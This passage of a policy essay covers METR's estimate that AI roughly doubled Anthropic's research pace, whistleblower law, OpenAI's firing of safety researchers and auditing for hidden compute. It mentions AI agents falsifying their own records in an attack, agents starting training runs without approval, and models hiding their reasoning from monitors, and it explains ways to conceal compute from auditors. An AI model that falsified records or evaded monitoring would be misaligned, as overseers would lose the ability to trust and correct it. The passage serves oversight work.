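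METR's account is compatible with that. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI's share grew over time and AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this conclusion, according to Cotra, so readers cannot tell whether the estimate came mainly from interviews, a calculation or records of particular discoveries.

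Whether a company has crossed a limit can depend on how much of its speedup is attributed to AI. The following calculations are not METR's. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that extra progress, it added 0.72 of the old rate, and Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate without AI.

| Wording of a limit | Result at METR's central estimates | Past the limit? |
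|---|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as in the reference period | 1.9 | Almost |
| AI alone has added enough to double the old rate | 1.72 | No |
| Progress is twice as fast as it would be today without AI | 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 | No |

Anthropic's policy is closest to the first wording, but adds the condition that AI is plausibly the cause. Total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet the second wording, if AI's share stayed at 80%. The third requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If good ideas had become harder to find and progress without AI would have fallen to 0.8 times the old rate, the result would be about 2.4 instead of 1.6.

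### How fast staff would have to work

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, used a simple model to estimate how much AI would have to speed up researchers for overall progress to double. The model assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The upper figure follows if algorithms and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, since the algorithms' contribution would have to grow from 0.5 to 1.5 to bring the total from 1 to 2.

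The model also treats staff time and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of staff speed. Tripling the rate with the same compute would require staff to work nine times as fast. After allowing for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it, she gets a range of about 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

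The next table applies her model to several speeds, but the calculations are not hers. They leave out that last adjustment and assume that algorithms contributed half of the earlier progress.

| Speed of research staff | Rate of improvement in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

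Other reasonable assumptions give quite different results, which is why Redwood Research and Anthropic disagreed widely about how fast staff would have to work.

The staff speeds in this model cover all of a person's work. Redwood Research describes a fourfold speed-up as staff doing four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. A researcher who writes code four times as fast but spends most of the day on other things would fall far short of that.

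### Why surveys and model tests are weak evidence

In Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

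People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between the programmers' beliefs and their actual times is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

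Changes in survey results over time are somewhat more useful than the result of any single survey, provided that the same people answer the same question. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, a doubling in their answers still reflects a real doubling. But employees excited by a new model may exaggerate more than before, and those who volunteer for a poll about it may be its most enthusiastic users.

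Measures of output have other faults. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a note that the figure still implies a substantial gain. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was no wordier or worse than the old and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model of the same general kind, eight times as much code doubles output if coding makes up a third of the value of research work, because the cube root of eight is two. If coding makes up a fifth, output rises only about 1.5 times.

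Kwa's conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree. He disclosed that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption about the code, because AI agents can produce long programs very easily. An auditor could test this assumption by asking engineers to compare random samples of old and new code without knowing which was which.

Scores on capability tests can rise much faster than research speeds up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* describes a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup grew about 17-fold in less than a year, far more than any estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration. A model can try many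 versions of a program and time each one, but researchers rarely get such quick and clear feedback on a new idea. Anthropic's real training code presumably also has much less waste to remove than the test code.

Tests of less clearly specified work are more relevant. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Such tests measure what a model can do, but not how much of a developer's research depends on it. The figures were also unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

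The evidence is more convincing when sources with different faults agree. Staff may exaggerate, code may be padded and the index may favour checkable tasks, but these errors are unlikely to produce the same result. METR concluded only that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is a modest claim, since the same evidence would also be consistent with several other speedup factors.

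### How Anthropic's own claims have held up

Before publishing the November estimate, METR had examined Anthropic's reasoning about automated research twice, for the company's February and August risk reports.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

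METR found a larger gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. A company's research can get much faster while its staff still make every important decision, so the absence of full automation is not evidence that research is moving at a normal pace.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important area of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR published a review of the report it first received and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It advised readers to use the first, which shows what Anthropic had been prepared to argue before the criticism.

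Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because models had saturated its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

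METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

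The August report and METR's estimate may differ partly because they use different comparisons. At METR's central figures for October, Anthropic was progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. Anthropic's statement that the work was not yet twice as fast could therefore have been accurate in August, even if progress was already approaching twice the historical rate. A reader of the public report could easily have confused the two comparisons.

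Anthropic's later published estimates had been rising towards METR's before METR's report appeared. Mowshowitz writes that the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7, so METR's figure of 1.9 was a fairly small increase.

METR's researchers had not expected a marked acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress, because ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of the assessment. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team came to believe in a rough doubling, though some disagreement remained. Their change of mind makes the conclusion more credible, since they were not just confirming what they already believed.

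### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's later agreement for employee-level access gives Anthropic a much narrower right to redact. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence in the 100-page report but left METR's main conclusions about risk intact.

The redacted material included a detailed description of the data METR had seen and the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

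Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended them more fully on the day of publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

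The safety argument has some force, because if one training method had caused much of the acceleration, publishing it could help every competitor. The argument is weaker for evidence that would be of little use to a rival, such as how METR estimated AI's share. Anthropic also benefits commercially from this secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

Readers can still check part of the case by comparing Anthropic's public models on public benchmarks to see whether they are improving faster. But readers can't repeat the calculation with the unreleased models, examine the evidence that most influenced METR, or test whether AI is responsible for any faster improvement. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question.

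Full publication might not have settled the matter either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second qualified evaluator would therefore be particularly valuable. It could receive the same 100 pages and the underlying data under the same confidentiality terms, make its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that number and its range, without revealing Anthropic's methods. If its estimate were 1.3, the public would learn that METR's conclusion depended heavily on judgement.

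The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators and their staff could then read the full report, though few of them could assess it without technical help.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its threshold, which is a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's report, believes Anthropic has already met it.

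The condition on AI's role is easier to meet, because "plausibly" is a low standard of proof and METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic would struggle to argue that this is implausible, especially since McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

It is less clear whether progress has been fast enough to cross the threshold. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below 2. The threshold also refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, whereas METR compared the recent rate with the general trend before October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained period was 10% quicker than that trend, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could search its records for such a period, and readers could not check whether it had chosen fairly.

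The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, which favours Cotra's view. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which an average over a whole year would partly hide. Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which METR knows but the public does not, are also relevant.

McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, where the company stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

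An outsider cannot confidently tell from METR's public evidence whether Anthropic's factor is above or below 2. The company could have avoided much of the dispute by stating in advance how it would treat uncertainty. If the threshold requires a central estimate of at least 2, Anthropic has not quite crossed it on the index. If it requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 2, Anthropic could progress at two and a half times the old rate for months before it had to act. A rule meant to give early warning should apply once there is a substantial chance that the true factor is above 2, and by that standard Anthropic should already treat the threshold as crossed.

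The company that applies the rule also has a stake in the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Rapid research could attract investors, while crossing the threshold could bring new obligations and more attention from regulators. Having an outside evaluator calculate the result with an agreed formula would leave less room for either motive to affect it.

### Faster research and a loop without humans

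Some reactions to METR's report went well beyond its findings to discuss what might follow from the present rate. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra described how the acceleration could compound as better models speed up researchers further. METR's evidence concerns research in which people use AI heavily and remain in control. McCandlish reads the report's conclusions as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

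Compounding would make a large difference. If Anthropic kept progressing at 1.9 times its old rate for three years, it would make about 5.7 years of progress at the old rate. If the factor itself multiplied by 1.9 each year, from 1.9 to 3.6 to 6.9, Anthropic would make more than 12 years of progress in the same time. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Even in the faster case, people could still be approving every training run.

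METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody else can check it for bottlenecks that METR missed.

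Outsiders can look for compounding without a company's internal data. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has increased the pace. Such records could show a broad acceleration, but they would not include anything a developer kept to itself.

Repeating METR's assessment every few months would be more direct. Evaluators would keep the same reference period and tasks, add harder tasks as models improved, and estimate the speedup factor again. But with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, a rise from 1.9 to 2.3 between two assessments could easily be measurement error. Anthropic could have trained several more models by the time a third or fourth assessment confirmed the trend.

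## Evidence from employees and whistleblowers

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees on the speed of the company's research. Employees can also tell outsiders about breaches that the records don't show. An engineer may know that a team ran experiments on computers outside the normal scheduler. A reviewer may admit to approving 200 changes from AI agents without opening them. An employee who attended the meeting may remember that managers narrowed the definition of a "training run" a week before a run that would have needed approval under the old one. An auditor with only the records could miss all of these, because the log would look complete, the signature would be valid and the definition would be in writing.

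### Four ways to report a breach

An employee who suspects a breach can tell the company, an outside auditor, a regulator or the public.

| Channel | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Managers did not know about the breach and are willing to stop it | Managers approved the breach, or fixing it would delay a release |
| Confidential talk with an auditor | The auditor can check the account against records, and staff may speak freely | The company controls who may talk, or what the auditor may publish |
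| Report to a regulator | The conduct may be unlawful, and the regulator can demand evidence | No law covers the conduct, or the regulator lacks technical staff |
| Public disclosure | The other channels have failed, or the danger is urgent | The employee has little legal protection, and the disclosure may expose real secrets |

Internal reports are the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but managers can ignore them. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Both details come from a letter by members of Congress, citing The New York Times, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses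 for years* (The Indian Express) reports that staff had also complained for years about weak protection of the company's secrets, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

A public warning about the general danger of AI can have a large effect without giving an auditor specifics to check, such as a training run, a date or a person who broke a rule. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development soon afterwards.

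### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report unlawful conduct, but many promises by AI developers are voluntary. For example, a developer might write in a blog post that no AI agent will start a training run without a person's approval, and then let agents start runs without it. An employee who reports this needs to know whether breaking the promise is unlawful.

**California's SB 53** bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's text of the law, these employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the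 state's AI transparency law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The boundary between the two groups is unclear. For example, an infrastructure engineer who notices an undeclared training run may not count as responsible for safety incidents. Late amendments also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

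A large developer must follow its published safety framework, so if the framework included the promise made in the blog post, an employee could report the unapproved runs as a violation. If the promise appeared only in the blog post, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the runs created a specific danger of catastrophe as the law defines it, and one unapproved run of modest size would rarely meet that test.

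SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). An officer or director accused in a report does not receive that summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*.

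The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025, where people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or if the authorities do not act in time.

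The directive covers conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of EU rules. Breaking the blog-post promise would therefore be covered only if the unapproved runs also violated a duty under the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk. Most of those duties depend on a model reaching the European market, so a report about a purely internal model might not qualify. Companies that sign the Commission's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks from the companies' models. This promise comes closer to covering the blog-post case, but it is also voluntary. A researcher employed in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel but would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal under European law.

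Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Under the House version on Congress.wiki, they could report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as long as they acted in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

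The bill covers violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. It does not cover a broken promise in itself, but an employee could report the unapproved runs if they created such a danger and the company did nothing about it.

| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover a broken voluntary promise? |
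|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly staff responsible for safety incidents; other employees for violations of law | Yes, if the promise is in a large developer's framework; otherwise only with a specific danger of catastrophe |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Only if the conduct also breaches the Act or defeats its purpose |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Only if the company also fails to respond to a specific danger or breaks federal law |

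None of these laws lists private auditors such as METR among those staff may report to. Legislators could close the other gap by protecting reports that a developer has broken any published safety commitment, whether or not the breach is unlawful or dangerous.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In an earlier dispute over what OpenAI's staff could say, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), the company dropped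 the clause against criticism from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. California's SB 53 now bars contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but it does not give that employee a right to speak to a journalist.

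On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a well-known paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Wang had helped promote the call for slower AI development that more than a thousand AI company employees signed.

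The Wall Street Journal's account, the fullest published, appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated about the Hugging Face investigation on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

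On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and found that disappearing messages were switched on in some of the chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

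The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Korbak says that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning.
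- Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in an open letter about their dismissal. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.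 It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders cannot tell from this which side is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, and disappearing messages could have erased evidence for or against the researchers. Employers also have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff. But the company could give the three a written explanation in private, and they say it has not. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming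 document with three outside researchers.

SB 53 might cover the warnings Balesni and Korbak gave inside the company if they reasonably believed there was a specific danger of catastrophe. Their conversations with METR are not on the law's list of protected reports. If they sued and showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

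Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired others who raised safety concerns or talked to oversight bodies. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, Constantin reported. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. All three researchers said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted, according to Mowshowitz.

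The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang fears employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Their open letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Such rules would also help the company by letting it show that a dismissed employee had broken one.

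### Paying people who report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities collect if their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer. The programme has paid more than $2 billion since Congress created it in 2010, according to Scher.

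There is some evidence that rewards work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers large American companies before the SEC programme began. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where an older law lets them claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in industries where that law did not apply. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to this kind of reward. However, researchers can count only discovered fraud.

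Rewards also attract poor reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. An agency that offers rewards therefore needs enough staff to sort through the reports.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty works badly when penalties are small. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000 for one violation, while Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. A whistleblower who reported a broken promise that carries no penalty would get nothing. A fund paid for by developers could instead offer fixed awards, such as $3 million for evidence that leads an independent investigator to confirm a serious undisclosed breach.

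The SEC's whistleblower programme could already cover some broken promises. If a developer knowingly misled investors by saying that people approved every training run, the statement might be securities fraud. An employee who came forward would then be reporting the false statement rather than the unapproved runs. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to the programme's awards.

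### How to build a reporting channel

The rules for a reporting channel should list everyone employees may report to. For limits on self-improvement, that list should include the company's board, the regulator and any auditor the company has appointed. The rules should also specify which apps staff may use and what subjects they may discuss. In the OpenAI dispute, a clear rule about Signal would have removed at least one source of disagreement.

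Employees should not have to copy secret code or model weights to make a report. They can give the project's name, a date, the computing cluster and the people involved, and the investigator can ask the company for the records. If a document is likely to disappear, the employee could deposit it in an encrypted system run by the auditor, which would keep the document and the messages. The company could not read them, but a judge could later check whether the employee had disclosed more than necessary.

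Contracts can also limit retaliation more effectively than a general promise. A developer could agree to give written reasons for any dismissal, and to let an independent lawyer review the evidence before it fires someone who has spoken to an auditor in the past year. The review should take only days so that the company can still act against a real leaker, and the company could suspend a suspected leaker's access at once. The auditor should also be told of the dismissal, since the loss of an important contact is relevant to an audit.

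Evidence from employees helps only if someone can investigate it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attacks and accused it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If an employee named the missing reports, an investigator could request them specifically, and a court could order the company to produce them.

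### Signed statements and interviews

Investigators can seek evidence from employees before anyone comes forward. Scher suggests that organisations regularly submit statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, each asserting that no prohibited research is under way or planned. These statements would come from people closer to the work than the chief executives who sign certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

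Five signatures are weak evidence if the signers know nothing about the subject. Suppose 40 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a hidden project. A random sample of five employees would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and an auditor would need to sample about 145 for a 95% chance. Choosing people by their work would be better, such as whoever schedules the largest computing jobs, pays the cloud bills, approves access to model weights or leads the main training team. The auditor should choose them, because a company with something to hide would pick people who did not know about it.

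The statement should also be specific. An employee can truthfully sign "I know of no recursive self-improvement" by defining the term narrowly. A statement such as "since 1 July, I have seen no agent start a training run before a person approved it" is harder to evade. Signers need a way to list exceptions, and they should send the statement directly to the auditor so that a manager cannot press them to remove one. Knowingly false statements would need a penalty, because otherwise a dishonest employee would risk nothing by signing.

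Interviews can reveal more because the auditor can ask follow-up questions. The auditor might ask each of ten engineers separately which projects used the most computing power last month, who approved them, and which work they were told not to discuss. If seven name a project that is missing from the company's list, the auditor has a specific record to look for. Questions about how someone reviewed a particular change are also harder to prepare for than questions about whether the company follows its policy. The company's lawyers should not attend, although the employee may want their own lawyer present.

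Apollo can publish what employees say only if it has independent proof or OpenAI confirms it. This rule matters most for evidence that exists only in people's memories. If an engineer described an unlogged project, Apollo might find no record of it, and OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm. A better rule would let Apollo report that several employees had independently given the same account, without naming them or revealing technical details.

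### Mistaken reports and missing witnesses

Most employees see only part of a company's work. An engineer who notices 5,000 chips running an unfamiliar job may have found a hidden training run or a large customer's workload. Security rules that divide projects between teams make it easier to mistake one for the other. Employees may also misremember, hold a grudge or hope for a reward.

Investigators can treat an employee's report as a reason to look for more evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a project, and that a certain kind of report is ten times as likely if the company is hiding one as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 34%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 84%. If both employees heard the story from the same colleague, the second report adds almost nothing, so investigators should ask each person what they saw themselves.

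The law should protect employees who report a breach by honest mistake, but not those who invent one. All three laws discussed above protect mistaken employees whose belief is reasonable. Investigators should keep the names of the accused confidential until they have checked the claim.

Automation may gradually reduce the number of people who could report a violation. If each of 50 people on a prohibited project independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If AI agents replace all but three of them, the chance falls to about 14%. A company could also choose those three for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

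AI agents are not yet a good substitute for human witnesses. An auditor could question them or ask them to report breaches, but the company controls their instructions and training, and agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own records. Scher points out, however, that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. Auditors could therefore reasonably demand much fuller logs of automated projects than of employees' work.

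Developers could also deliberately keep some human witnesses. A rule might require at least five people from three departments to know the aims and results of every large research project, and let an auditor interview any of them. This would take little of their time, but they would have to understand the work well enough to notice when something was wrong.

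## Searching for undeclared work, with lessons from arms control

Without a tip from an employee, an auditor can examine only what the company lists. In the earlier example of a compute audit, the auditor counted 200,000 declared chips and accounted for nearly all their working hours. Those figures could all be correct even if the company were running an unlisted project on another 5,000 chips in a rented building. Weapons inspectors have faced the same problem for decades and have missed large programmes that governments did not declare.

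### Where work could escape an audit

| Where the work is | Why the audit could miss it | Where it may leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster bought or rented through another company | The auditor counts chips only at listed sites | Chip sales, rental payments and electricity use |
| A contractor | The contractor runs experiments on its own computers and hands over only the results | Invoices, and code or data passing between the companies |
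| A foreign affiliate | It is a separate legal entity, perhaps outside the audit contract and the regulator's reach | Transfers of money, staff and model weights |
| A project under another name | The chips and staff are on the list, but the description is false | Samples of computing jobs, and staff who know the real purpose |

A developer could hide work fairly cheaply by renting chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 5,000 of them would cost about $22 million for 90 days, or 0.1% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

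Financial auditors look for hidden debts by checking that each payment and supplier's statement is reflected in the accounts. An AI auditor could similarly trace every payment above $1 million to a cloud provider, data-centre owner or chip seller to a declared cluster. This would expose the $22 million rental unless an affiliate had paid for it from its own account, so the audit contract should cover affiliates' payments too. Some omissions will be innocent; for example, a developer that buys a start-up may forget to list the start-up's chips.

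### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the 1990s, its inspectors mainly measured the nuclear material a state had declared and checked that none was missing. The Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol* explains the reasoning. The system's designers assumed that most states could not afford a separate, secret supply of nuclear material, and that others would easily notice one. Some governments also feared industrial espionage, so the rules confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

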